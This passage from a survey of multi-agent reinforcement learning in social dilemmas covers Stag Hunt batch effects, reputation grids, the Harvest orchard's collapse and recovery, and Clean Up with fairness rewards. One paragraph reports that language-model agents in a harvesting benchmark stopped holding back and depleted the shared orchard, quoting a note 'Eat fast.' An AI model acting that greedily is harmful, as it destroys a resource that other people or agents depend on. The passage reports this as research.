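The preference equation doesn't account for chance. Actual learners update from a limited number of experiences, called a batch, and the average reward in a small batch can be far from the true average. Geng and colleagues show that the random fluctuations in a Q-table shrink in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of rounds in the batch, so making the batch four times as large halves them.

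The effect appears in a single-round Stag Hunt. Two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 2 and the cooperator earns 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both attractors. In 100 runs that began with defection, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.1, agents with smaller batches moved to cooperation faster, while those with large batches kept defecting.

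A small calculation shows how luck can cause a switch to cooperation. When both agents prefer defection, each still cooperates by accident in 5% of rounds. Leaving out future rewards, which add the same amount to both entries, the Q-table settles at 0.2 for cooperation and 1.05 for defection. Suppose the agent cooperates in only one round of a batch, and its partner happens to cooperate in the same round. The reward of 4 raises the entry for cooperation to 0.58. Two more such batches raise it to 1.23, and cooperation becomes the preferred action. This almost never happens with large batches, because the agent averages over many accidental acts of cooperation, most of which earned nothing.

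For large batches, the expected time to escape grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{B\,G^2}{\alpha\,\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here G is the gap between the two entries that must close by chance, and σ² measures how much the rewards vary. With the values above, the exponent for leaving defection is about 0.47B, so adding ten rounds per batch makes leaving take roughly a hundred times longer. The exponent for leaving cooperation is about 41 times as large, because the gap is wider and the rewards that agents usually see there vary much less.

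The formula assumes that an agent plays against a copy of itself, so both switch at the same moment. Two separate learners should find it harder to escape, because an agent that switches alone earns close to nothing until its partner switches too.

Whether chance favours cooperation depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 3.5 instead of 2, then under rare exploration the agents would leave cooperation more easily than defection, because an agent would lose only 0.5 by defecting alone. Geng and colleagues prove that agents escape defection more often than cooperation whenever the payoffs for mutual and lone cooperation add up to more than those for mutual and lone defection. In the example, 4 + 0 exceeds 2 + 1 but not 3.5 + 1.

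The same mechanism explains why permanent defectors learned to cooperate in Geng's two-state simulation, which used batches of 64 rounds. Defection remains an attractor in that game at every exploration rate, so the averaged dynamics alone could not have moved these agents to cooperation. In the group version, agents with fewer connections collected fewer rounds between updates and reached cooperation sooner.

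### A lucky round and an invisible decline

Luck can also shift a whole group's behavior at once. In *The coupling effect between the environment and strategies*, Di, Zhou and colleagues (2023) simulated 60 agents whose environment is rich only if at least 70% of them cooperate. Everyone receives −1 in a poor environment, while in a rich one defectors receive 1 and cooperators receive 0.8.

For the first 688 steps, too few agents cooperated to reach the 70% threshold. Both actions earned −1, so the agents learned no preference and chose between them at random. At step 689, enough agents happened to cooperate at once. The reward jumped, each agent's learning rule reinforced the action it had just taken, and the group became orderly within a few steps. If each of 60 agents cooperates with probability one half, at least 42 of them will do so about once in 750 steps, so the wait was about as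 long as one would expect. A group of 600 with the same 70% threshold would almost never reach it by chance.

Cooperation collapsed at step 1081. The collapse looked abrupt because the share of cooperators had stayed above the threshold until then, but the agents' estimates had been shifting gradually toward defection. Whenever a cooperator tried defection, it received 1 instead of 0.8, which raised its estimate for defection. When a brief disturbance began at step 820, every agent's estimates for cooperation and defection were at least 0.5 apart, and the group recovered quickly. By step 1080, the gap was below 0.3 for nine agents. These nine switched first, which took the share of cooperators below the threshold. The cycle then began again, so cooperation in this model is a long-lived phase rather than an attractor.

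### Reputation and a collapse that is hard to undo

In a large population, agents can also switch place by place. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, put 10,000 Q-learners on a 100 × 100 grid, where each plays a donation game with its four nearest neighbours. Cooperation costs b and gives the neighbour 1 + b, so a higher b means a stronger temptation to defect. Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1, which rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. The reputation of the neighbourhood changes what an agent learns from:

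$$F = (1-r)\times \text{own payoff} + r \times \text{neighbours' average payoff}$$

Here r is the average reputation of the four neighbours. An agent learns almost entirely from its own payoff when its neighbours are defectors, but mostly from its neighbours' payoffs when they are respected cooperators. The agents are therefore not purely selfish, and the model is not evidence that reputation would help agents rewarded only with their own payoff.

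An act of cooperation lowers an agent's own payoff by b and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + b)/4. Cooperation is therefore the better action if

$$r > \frac{4b}{1+5b}$$

At b = 0.47 the threshold is 0.56. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, an agent needs at least three cooperating neighbours out of four to reach it. An isolated cooperator falls short, but a compact cluster can persist.

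In the simulations, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, cooperation could take over the whole grid when b was at most 0.42. Beyond that range, it gave way abruptly to full defection. Around b = 0.47, the result depended on the random starting conditions, and about 80% of the agents ended up cooperating in some runs and none in others. Defection spread first in both kinds of run. A cooperative cluster that survived and grew large enough then spread slowly across the grid over tens of millions of steps, but if the clusters shrank, cooperation disappeared within about 100,000 steps.

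When cooperation collapses, agents also lose their good reputations. Lowering b a little does not restore them, because agents with disreputable neighbours learn only from their own payoff, which always favours defection. Zhao and colleagues calculated this hysteresis in a simplified theory that tracks pairs of neighbours. In the theory, cooperation collapses at about b = 0.45 as b rises, and follows a different curve as b falls again. Their simulations confirm that two outcomes are possible at the same b, but do not confirm the full loop, because they used new random starts and did not raise and lower b within a single run.

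### When average behaviour changes the payoffs

Two outcomes can arise without reputation, clusters or any concern for the future. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) models a population that shares a resource n, ranging from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant). Each agent keeps one estimate per action and has no discount factor. The mean-field theory replaces each agent's actual neighbours with the population average.

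In the reinforcing version, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma when the resource is depleted and favour cooperation when it is abundant. With the payoffs used, the advantage of cooperating is (2n − 1)(1 + x), where x is now the average probability of cooperation. Cooperation pays if the resource is more than half full, whatever the others do. The resource in turn grows only if

$$x > \frac{1}{1+\theta}$$

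where θ is the strength of a cooperator's contribution relative to a defector's damage. The required share of cooperation is 91% for θ = 0.1, 50% for θ = 1 and 33% for θ = 2.

The outcome depends on the agents' initial estimates and the initial resource level. If the estimates favour defection and the resource is low, the resource runs out and cooperation stays rare, even with θ = 2. Starting with estimates more favourable to cooperation, or with more of the resource, can lead the same agents to abundance and high cooperation.

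A fast-changing environment can also settle the outcome before the agents have learned anything, because an empty resource never recovers in Wang and colleagues' model. Suppose that 20% of agents cooperate, the resource is half full and θ = 2. In the slowest environment they tested, one round lowers the resource from 0.50 to 0.49, which leaves time to learn. In the fastest, one round empties it. With low initial cooperation, only the slowest of the four environments recovered. Quick feedback can therefore ruin a group that has yet to learn to cooperate, even though, as noted earlier, it makes cooperation easier to sustain among agents that already do.

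### Which of the jumps are thresholds

A parameter value at which an attractor vanishes is a true threshold, because even perfectly averaged learning has to move when the parameter crosses it. The jumps at η ≈ 0.89 and η ≈ 4.66 occur at such thresholds. They come from the feedback between behaviour and environment, not from exploration itself. In an ordinary donation game with c = 1, the environment never changes and D is always −1. Under the same learning rule, the probability of cooperation then rises steeply at first but without a jump, from 0.12 at η = 0.5 to 0.34 at 1.5, 0.42 at 3 and 0.45 at 5.5.

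Reversing the feedback can make the change gradual too. Wang and colleagues tested a compensatory version, in which abundance favours defection and scarcity favours cooperation. If the resource settles between its extremes, it neither grows nor shrinks, so the share of cooperation must equal 1/(1 + θ). This share falls smoothly from 0.91 to 0.33 as θ rises from 0.1 to 2. In their simulations, different starting conditions led to similar long-run levels unless the resource ran out first.

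When two attractors coexist, averaging over many runs can hide the jump. In Zhao's model, each run near the transition ends in either high or low cooperation, and more runs end in low cooperation as b increases. The average therefore declines gradually, although hardly any population cooperates at the average level.

Larger populations make a chance escape like the one in Di's model much rarer, while in other models they make the dividing line between cooperation and defection sharper. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) simulated populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents that learn how to respond to a partner's last move, with 25 populations for each setting. Larger populations had a narrower range of benefit-to-cost ratios in which some ended in cooperation and others in defection, and they favoured cooperation overall. Zhao and colleagues report their main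 results for a single grid size, so it is unclear how wide the range with two outcomes would be on a larger grid.

Other models have more than one jump. Zheng and colleagues describe a public goods game among overlapping groups in which cooperation jumps from none to moderate, and then from moderate to high, as the multiplier increases. A chessboard-like arrangement of cooperators and defectors helps the first jump and hinders the second.

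Exactly where a threshold falls also depends on how the agents learn. *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) compared theory with independent Q-learning in a competitive game where agents choose positions from which to attract resources. With Q-learning, the symmetric equilibrium became unstable near the predicted point, but the threshold differed systematically from that of the idealised dynamics. Those dynamics assume that agents know their payoffs perfectly and adjust continuously.

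## Apple harvesting: learning that depletes a shared resource and then restores it

The models so far have a handful of states and two actions. In an orchard that agents have to walk around, an agent would have to discover the habit of restraint. Perolat and colleagues built the founding experiment of this kind, the commons game, in 2017. Later versions are called Harvest and Commons Harvest.

### The orchard

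Twelve agents move around a grid with apples on it. An agent's only reward is 1 for each apple it collects. A new apple can grow where an agent has collected one, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of that spot.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | never regrows |
| **1 or 2** | 1% | 100 steps |
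| **3 or 4** | 5% | 20 steps |
| **5 or more** | 10% | 10 steps |

A patch that the agents have picked bare stays bare until the episode ends, after about 1,000 steps, and the orchard resets.

Agents can also fire a "time-out beam", which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target can't pick apples while it is out of the game, and the shooter loses a little time chasing and aiming.

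All twelve agents are independent Q-learners with γ = 0.99 that use a small neural network instead of a table. Each sees only the part of the map around and ahead of it. They start by acting entirely at random (ε = 1), and ε gradually falls to 0.1.

As a rough calculation, suppose a patch has one apple left, with twelve empty spots within two squares of it. Each spot refills with probability 0.01 per step, so the patch yields 0.12 apples per step for as long as the last apple stays. With a discount factor of 0.99, these future apples are worth 0.12 × 0.99/0.01, or about 11.9, to a lone owner who picks each one as it appears, while eating the last apple now is worth 1. (The owner would do even better by leaving more apples.) If twelve agents share the future apples equally, each agent's share is worth about 1, no more than the last apple itself, and nothing if another agent eats that apple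 first.

### Collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues call the three phases of training naivety, tragedy and maturity.

| | Naivety | Tragedy | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Episodes** | up to about 900 | about 900 to 1,500 | from about 1,500 |
| **Apples collected** | close to the maximum | at worst, less than half the initial level | slightly above the initial level |
| **Orchard during an episode** | plentiful throughout | bare by about step 500 | lasts to the end |
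| **Use of the beam** | agents learn to stop | little | grows steadily |

Random agents harvest well because they pick apples only when they happen upon them, which leaves enough behind for quick regrowth. Over the first 900 episodes, they learn to head for the densest patches. They also learn not to fire the beam, since removing a rival brings no benefit when there are enough apples for everyone.

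The same learning eventually causes the collapse, because each agent now picks as fast as it can and the trees have no time to recover. The regrowth rule probably explains why the decline is so abrupt when skill improves only gradually. Faster picking thins out the apples, thinner patches regrow more slowly, and a patch that reaches zero stays empty for the rest of the episode. The sustainability measure had been falling steadily since the start of training, an early warning like the one in Di's model, where the agents' estimates shifted long before cooperation collapsed.

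The beam then becomes useful because, when few apples are left, an agent that removes a rival can take the apple the rival was about to take. The agents learn this around episode 1,500 and go on to fire at one another when apples are more and more plentiful.

The harvest recovers because an agent that is out of the game cannot pick apples. If every agent were hit once every 50 steps, each would be away half the time, and the orchard would have to support six harvesters instead of twelve. The peace measure counts the agents in play, so it has to fall for this kind of recovery to happen.

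The beam helped preserve the orchard, although none of the agents fired it for that purpose. In a control experiment without the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode, and sustainability ended up considerably lower.

Late in training, the agents probably use the beam more than is good for the group. Perolat and colleagues mixed agents that used the beam (shooters) with agents that did not, and compared their returns. After 500 episodes, replacing a shooter with a non-shooter lowered everyone's return. After 3,000 episodes, a shooter earned more than a non-shooter whatever the mix, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to shoot. But the average return was highest with seven non-shooters and five shooters (or six of each, by one reviewer's reading of the graph), so the beam creates a second social dilemma even as it relieves the first.

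### Territory and walls

The lone-agent check described earlier supports this account. The map was so small that even a random player sometimes picked every apple, yet the learner came close to the best possible route. The learning rule could therefore produce restraint when no other agent could take the apples the learner left.

Perolat and colleagues then tested whether an agent could create that situation for itself in a crowd by giving the beam to only one of the twelve. That agent learned to hold a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out, kept a healthy stock of apples inside, and earned more than they did. The eleven without a beam generally stripped the rest of the map. This fits a standard economic argument that owners who can keep others out have a reason to protect future harvests. Lobster fishers and people in laboratory versions of the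 game have also developed territories.

In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam again, but walls divided the map into regions. The layout of the walls determined how easily an agent could keep the others out of a region.

| Map | Did the early leader keep its advantage? |
|---|---|
| **One entrance to each region** | for a time |
| **One entrance, one region richer than the rest** | yes, the others never caught up |
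| **Three entrances to each region** | no |
| **No inner walls** | no |

The early leader is the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes. Where agents could easily keep others away from the apples, the first to learn to do so could take most of them for a long time. The agents were identical at the start, so the inequality came from the map and luck in learning.

### Is recovery by exclusion a good outcome?

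The recovery is an improvement by efficiency and sustainability. The group collects more apples than it did during the collapse and slightly more than it did at the start, and the orchard lasts through the episode. But the start is a low standard because the agents were acting at random then. Efficiency also reflects an agent's removal only through the missed apples. If 25 steps out of play stood for an injury or the loss of a fishing licence, the sum of rewards would leave out most of the harm.

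The mature group scores lower on peace than the collapsed one. But a low score does not necessarily mean that any agent collects fewer apples, because an agent that spends half its time out of play may still collect more than it would in a depleted orchard.

Equality depends on the map. With no walls or many entrances, the agents take turns being excluded and no early leader stays ahead. With a single entrance, inequality rises, and it persists in the map with one rich region. Judging the outcome by the worst-off agent would require knowing how much the agents outside the walls collect compared with what they would have had in the collapse, which Perolat and colleagues don't report.

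Equality is also a poor indicator of the collapse itself. In Harvest experiments reported in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), all the methods tested had high equality, including two whose agents earned little reward and left hardly any apples on the map by the end.

In the published version of their paper, Perolat and colleagues conclude more broadly that trial and error without advanced cognitive abilities may sometimes be enough to manage a commons. The "sometimes" matters because they don't state how many training runs produced the curves for the three phases, although a reviewer asked, and later work has found the collapse much easier to reproduce than the recovery.

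### The collapse is robust, the recovery is not

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced both the collapse and the recovery with the same kind of Q-learning. They then trained agents on the same reward with proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method. These agents overharvested and never recovered, even after prolonged training and across a range of settings.

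Caftory and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the two methods use experience. Proximal policy optimisation learns only from what the current policies produce, so once every agent is greedy, the agents have only the results of greedy behaviour to learn from. Q-learning with a neural network stores old experience and keeps learning from it, including episodes from before the collapse.

That can't be the whole explanation. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) trained ten agents that had a beam, using the same family of Q-learning, and found no recovery either. The average return peaked near 67 early in training and declined to about 50, while the average time of collection fell from about step 480 to step 260. Wu's agents saw only five squares in each direction, whereas Perolat's saw twenty squares ahead. A shorter view may make it harder to defend a territory, though neither study tested this.

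Selfish learners collect far less than the orchard could yield. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in *SocialJax*, a set of fast simulations of social dilemmas, on an open map with slower regrowth. When only one apple remains nearby, an empty spot regrows its apple once every 1,000 steps on average, compared with every 100 in the original. Agents that learned from their own reward had an average return of 67 and left about one apple on the map, while agents that all received the group's total reward averaged 420 and left about 24. Willis and colleagues use a seven-agent version to measure how much reward sharing is needed between those extremes, as a later section describes.

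Walls limit the damage selfish agents do in these simulations too. Guo and colleagues placed selfish agents among restrained ones. On the open map, a single selfish agent severely damaged everyone's returns by taking the last apple in patch after patch. Causing the same damage on a map with two separate rooms required more than one selfish agent, since an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

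Foresight does not protect a restrained agent either. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight large language models in a harvesting game where agents had to discover the value and regrowth of each kind of apple. Teams of five copies of one model played five rounds on the same map, keeping notes between rounds. Every team exhausted the orchard in every round. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it productive for much longer than the others by waiting for regrowth, but from the third round almost all its copies concluded that holding back did not benefit them. In a mixed team with four other models, it stopped holding back, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the weaker models. In one note it wrote, correctly for its situation, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

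### Rewarding restraint directly

If agents don't learn restraint when rewarded only for apples, a designer can change the reward. Wu gave each agent its own reputation, a number between −1 and 1, as an extra reward at every step. An agent's reputation falls when another agent sees it eat one of the last two apples in view, and rises when it stands next to such an apple and leaves it uneaten. Firing at an agent with a good reputation also lowers the shooter's reputation. The agents can exchange opinions.

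Average returns rose above 110 apples, more than double the level without reputation, and agents fired at one another less. Agents collected the most apples when every agent heard every opinion, but their shares were less equal, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation became a target everywhere and had little chance to repair it. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gain without making shares less equal.

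Wu wrote the rules for what counts as good conduct, and at each step a perfect reputation adds as much reward as collecting an apple. This bonus can easily exceed the reward from harvesting, so these agents did not discover by themselves that restraint is beneficial.

Caftory and colleagues leave the rules to be learned. They score whole episodes by a group measure such as efficiency, and train a neural network to assign a reward r̂ to each observation and action so that better episodes receive higher totals. If s_x and s_y are the total predicted rewards of episodes x and y, the network's probability that x is the better one is

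$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}$$

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities agree with the actual ranking. Each agent then learns from the predicted reward instead of from the apples it eats. With this reward, agents trained by proximal policy optimisation escaped the collapse. When the network compared whole episodes, each combining all agents' experience, it learned to give a lower reward for eating an apple with no neighbouring apples than for eating one with four, without being given the rule for how apples regrow.

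In one version of the method, ranking by efficiency alone let equality decline steadily during training, while ranking by efficiency multiplied by equality kept equality high without reducing efficiency. Whoever chooses the ranking still has to judge how much each group measure matters, but the ranking makes that judgement explicit.

### Cooperative resilience

Perolat's agents recovered over hundreds of episodes from a collapse they had caused. Related work examines how well a group copes, within a single episode, with disruptions outside its control. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) proposed measuring this by comparing a group's performance under disruption with its performance under normal conditions. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) derived rewards from this measure in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in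 Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*.

They track four indicators during an episode: how much each agent has eaten, how many apples remain, how unequal consumption is, and how long agents wait between apples. For each indicator k, the score is

$$\rho_k = \frac{t_d + F_k\,\Delta t_f + R_k\,\Delta t_r}{t_d + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}$$

The disruption begins at step t_d. Performance declines for Δt_f steps and then recovers for Δt_r steps. F_k is the average ratio of an indicator's value with the disruption to its value without it during the decline, and R_k is the same average during the recovery. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues write F_k and R_k as integrals over each period. Dividing each integral by the length of its period gives an average that matches the interpretation in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), where a score of 1 means that the group did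 as well as it would have without the disruption. Inequality and waiting times rise when performance declines, so their ratios have to be inverted.

Suppose a disruption occurs at step 500 of a 1,000-step episode. The number of apples falls over the next 100 steps, averaging 60% of normal, and then averages 80% over the remaining 400. The score is (500 + 60 + 320)/1,000 = 0.88. The 500 steps before the disruption count in full, so even a group that lost all its apples at step 500 and never regained any would score 0.5. Scores are therefore comparable only between episodes with the same timing.

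The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four indicators, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If three indicators score 0.9 and one scores 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the harmonic mean is 0.6.

To infer a reward, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues recorded 500 episodes of two agents moving at random on an 8 × 8 grid with one tree of 16 apples. Halfway through each episode, they removed some of the apples but always left at least one. They ranked the episodes by resilience and searched for a reward function that gives higher-ranked episodes higher totals. One method used the same probability formula as Caftory and colleagues. The other required the better episode's total to exceed the worse one's by a set margin:

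$$\min_\theta \sum_{i \succ j} \max\Big(0,\; \delta_{ij} - \Big[\sum_{s \in i} R(s;\theta) - \sum_{s \in j} R(s;\theta)\Big]\Big)$$

Here R(s; θ) is the reward for being in state s, θ is the set of weights to be learned, and δ is the margin. A pair adds nothing to the sum once the better episode leads by at least δ.

Some of the resulting rewards produced resilient groups that hardly ate. This is a weakness of the score, which compares a group with its own undisrupted performance, so a group that never achieves much can still score high. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also selected for a large harvest. The version they chose adds the inferred reward, which is the same for both agents, to each agent's own reward for eating. The inferred reward uses six features they designed by hand, including the number of apples left, each agent's distance from the nearest apple and the density of apples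 around it.

The researchers tested agents trained on this hybrid reward in 500 episodes of up to 5,000 steps with three disruptions, which were a removal of apples, a period of slower regrowth, and a period when one agent moved at random. The agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, far less often than the agents in any comparison group. They also ate more apples in total and kept the orchard alive longer. One agent ranged widely while the other stayed along one edge, so they rarely competed for the same apple.

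The result for resilience itself is weaker. The hybrid agents scored significantly higher than random agents and agents rewarded only for eating, but not significantly higher than agents trained with QMIX, a method that trains a team jointly. A larger test with four agents and three trees gave similar results. It ran for 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, with one disruption.

| Training | Resilience | Apples eaten | Episode length | Last apple eaten |
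|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hybrid reward** | 0.89 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| **Reward for eating only** | 0.81 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| **Random actions** | 0.27 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The differences in harvest and episode length between the first two rows are statistically significant, but the difference in resilience is not. The method makes these groups more productive and less likely to destroy their resource, but it is less clear that it makes them better at absorbing shocks.

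The resilience ranking's contribution is also unclear. The hybrid agents share part of their reward, and that reward depends directly on the state of the orchard. Either feature might prevent overharvesting without reference to disruptions. Caftory and colleagues avoided the collapse by ranking episodes on efficiency alone. A comparison with a hybrid reward inferred from total harvest would help settle the question.

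To score an episode, the method also needs the full state of the orchard, the time the disruption began and a matching run without the disruption. A simulation can provide all three, but the manager of a real fishery would have to estimate what the catch would have been otherwise.

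## River cleaning: giving agents a concern for others

Agents can preserve a shared orchard by each taking a little less, but a public good needs some agents to do work that benefits everyone. The standard simulation of this problem is a river-cleaning game called Clean Up. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game, along with agents that are rewarded for collecting apples but penalized for inequality. Researchers have since tried several other ways of giving agents a concern for others.

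### The river and the orchard

The original game has five agents, an apple field, and a river some distance away. An agent earns 1 for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning. At each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Every episode begins with the waste at that level, so the agents can't eat until at least one of them has cleaned.

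The cleaning beam works only at short range, so an agent has to leave the apples to use it. Keeping the amount of waste steady requires removing one patch every two steps on average throughout the episode. Agents can also fine one another, which lowers the firing agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

### Why selfish agents clean too little

Suppose an agent misses picking 5 apples while it makes a trip to clean the river, and the cleaning makes 15 more apples grow, which all the agents share equally. In a group of five, the cleaner gets 3 of the new apples and ends up 2 worse off, while each of the others gains 3. In a group of two, the cleaner gets 7.5 and ends up 2.5 better off.

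Small groups of selfish learners do clean the river. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* trained pairs of agents, each on its own reward, and in all ten trials one agent cleaned regularly while the other hardly cleaned. Once one agent keeps the apples growing, its partner has much less reason to help. The selfish learners that Hughes and colleagues trained in the five-agent game, however, did not reach a good outcome.

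Credit assignment makes cleaning even harder to learn. The resulting apples appear later, in another part of the map, and other agents eat most of them, whereas staying in the orchard brings a reward within a few steps.

The agents can't all clean at once, because then nobody eats, whereas in the orchard they can all show restraint. They have to settle who cleans and for how long, so a group can be productive but very unequal.

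### A penalty for inequality

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. Each agent learns from the modified reward

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

Here rᵢ is the ordinary reward at that step and N is the number of agents. The weight α sets the penalty for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β sets the penalty for having more, which they compare to guilt. Two agents rarely eat at the same step, so the formula compares smoothed rewards, which are running totals that fade over time:

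$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

The number λ, like the discount factor γ, controls how quickly old rewards fade. Every agent can see everyone's smoothed reward.

Take three agents whose smoothed rewards are 6, 3 and 0. The middle agent is 3 behind one agent and 3 ahead of the other, so its penalty is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\times 3 + \frac{\beta}{2}\times 3 = 1.5\alpha + 1.5\beta$$

Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, the middle agent loses 7.5 per step for being behind, or 0.075 per step for being ahead.

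The agent can escape the penalty for being behind by fining the leader. Fining lowers its own reward by 1 and the leader's smoothed reward from 6 to −44, so no other agent is ahead of it. It can reduce the penalty for being ahead by cleaning the river so that apples grow for the agent with nothing.

Even with a small β, the penalty for a reward adds up, because it applies at every step until the smoothed reward has faded. If smoothed rewards fade by 5% per step, one apple adds a total of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 to them over time. For an agent that is ahead of everyone, the penalties for that apple then total 20 × 0.05 = 1, which equals the reward for collecting it.

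### What each penalty did

| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty for having more** | large improvement | small improvement |
| **Penalty for having less** | no improvement | large improvement, even with one such agent among five |

In Clean Up, groups of five agents penalized for having more than others found solutions in which two agents consistently removed large amounts of waste. Cleaning is the quickest way to reduce this penalty because it feeds the agents that have less. The penalty for having less brought no benefit, since a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

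In Harvest, one agent with a penalty for having less than others was enough to preserve the orchard, because it fined the agents that overharvested. The group ate many more apples, but the fines offset much of the gain.

Both penalties work partly by solving the credit assignment problem. An agent that takes too much, or sees another agent do so, receives a penalty immediately, whereas the effect on its reward would otherwise come hundreds of steps later. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the penalties, and the benefit disappeared.

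In the donation game, the penalty for having more favors cooperation only if the other agent also cooperates. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 3 and ends up 4 ahead, so it receives 3 − 4β after the penalty. Cooperating earns 2, which is better if β exceeds 1/4, or c/(b + c) in general. Against a defector, though, a cooperator still earns −1 instead of the 0 it would get by defecting. A large enough penalty therefore removes greed (the incentive to exploit a cooperator) but not fear (the incentive to avoid being exploited), and the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

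In Clean Up, an agent with only this penalty loses no reward when it falls behind others, so it has no incentive to resist a selfish agent that never cleans. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such agents are easy to exploit and that cooperation succeeds only if most of the group has the penalty.

Changing the reward may also assume the altruism it is meant to explain. Hughes and colleagues criticise training every agent on the group's total reward for this reason. Their own method makes weaker assumptions, but they did choose α and β by searching for values that worked. They defend giving agents a dislike of inequality on the grounds that many people have one. In experiments where one person decides how much of a sum to give a stranger, most offer between 10% and 50%, while a purely selfish person would offer nothing. The simulations show what this preference can achieve once agents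 have it, but not how selfish agents would come to have it.

### Altruism and fairness in one objective

Disliking inequality is not the same as wanting others to do well. A group in which nobody eats has no inequality at all. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which appeared in July 2026 but carries the reference format of a 2022 conference, combines the two motives. For two agents, its utility is

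$$u = \big(w\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

R stands for future returns, so an agent does not count as poor just because it spent the last few steps cleaning. The weight w sets how much the agent's own return counts, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. The Clean Up experiments used w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. The next table compares three ways of dividing 10 apples.

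| Own return | Partner's return | Utility at ρ = 1 | Utility at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 1.7 |

At ρ = 1 the agent is purely altruistic and would rather give everything away than share equally, while at ρ = 0.2 it strongly prefers to share equally.

The researchers trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean Up, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They ran ten trials for each method.

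| What each agent learned from | Group reward per step | Cleaning actions per step | Trials in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruism and fairness** | 0.31 | 0.30 | 9 |
| **Average of both rewards** | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0 |
| **Inequity aversion** | 0.14 | 0.17 | 2 |
| **Own reward** | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 |

Agents that learned from the average reward cleaned almost as much as those with the combined utility, but one agent did all the cleaning and the pair earned 42% less. Agents that shared the cleaning got more apples per cleaning action.

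Further trials varied the two motives separately. Agents cleaned more when they gave more weight to their partner's return, but equality fell sharply when they gave almost no weight to their own. A stronger preference for equality did not change the total amount of cleaning, but it led agents to divide the work and the rewards more evenly. All the Clean Up trials used pairs, where even selfish agents do some cleaning, so they provide little evidence about larger groups.

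Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, combine the motives with logarithms. Agent i maximises

$$J_i = \log V_i + a\sum_{j \neq i}\log V_j$$

where Vⱼ is the return agent j can expect and a, from 0 to 1, is the level of altruism. An extra apple adds about 1/Vⱼ to the logarithm, so it counts five times as much for an agent that expects 2 apples as for one that expects 10. At a = 1, all agents maximise the same sum of logarithms, a criterion that communications engineers call proportional fairness.

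For two-player dilemmas, Xu and colleagues derive the altruism needed to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the reward for exploiting a cooperator and S the reward of the exploited agent, the threshold is

$$a = \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

whenever T exceeds R. All rewards must be positive, so the donation game needs a constant added first. Adding 2 gives T = 5, R = 4 and S = 1, and a threshold of 0.16. Adding 10 raises the threshold to 0.28. The constant makes no difference to selfish agents, but the logarithms make it matter here.

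In Clean Up, Xu and colleagues trained seven agents with separate networks and episodes of only 100 steps. At a = 1, the group ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents that maximised the sum of returns. In the group that maximised the sum, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient approached 0.8. They attribute this to the credit assignment problem that comes with a shared reward.

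The group ate the most when a was 0.7, and less under full altruism or when a was as low as 0.2. Xu and colleagues have no proof that learning converges, and the version that performed best departs from their theory.

### When the agent's interest and the group's conflict

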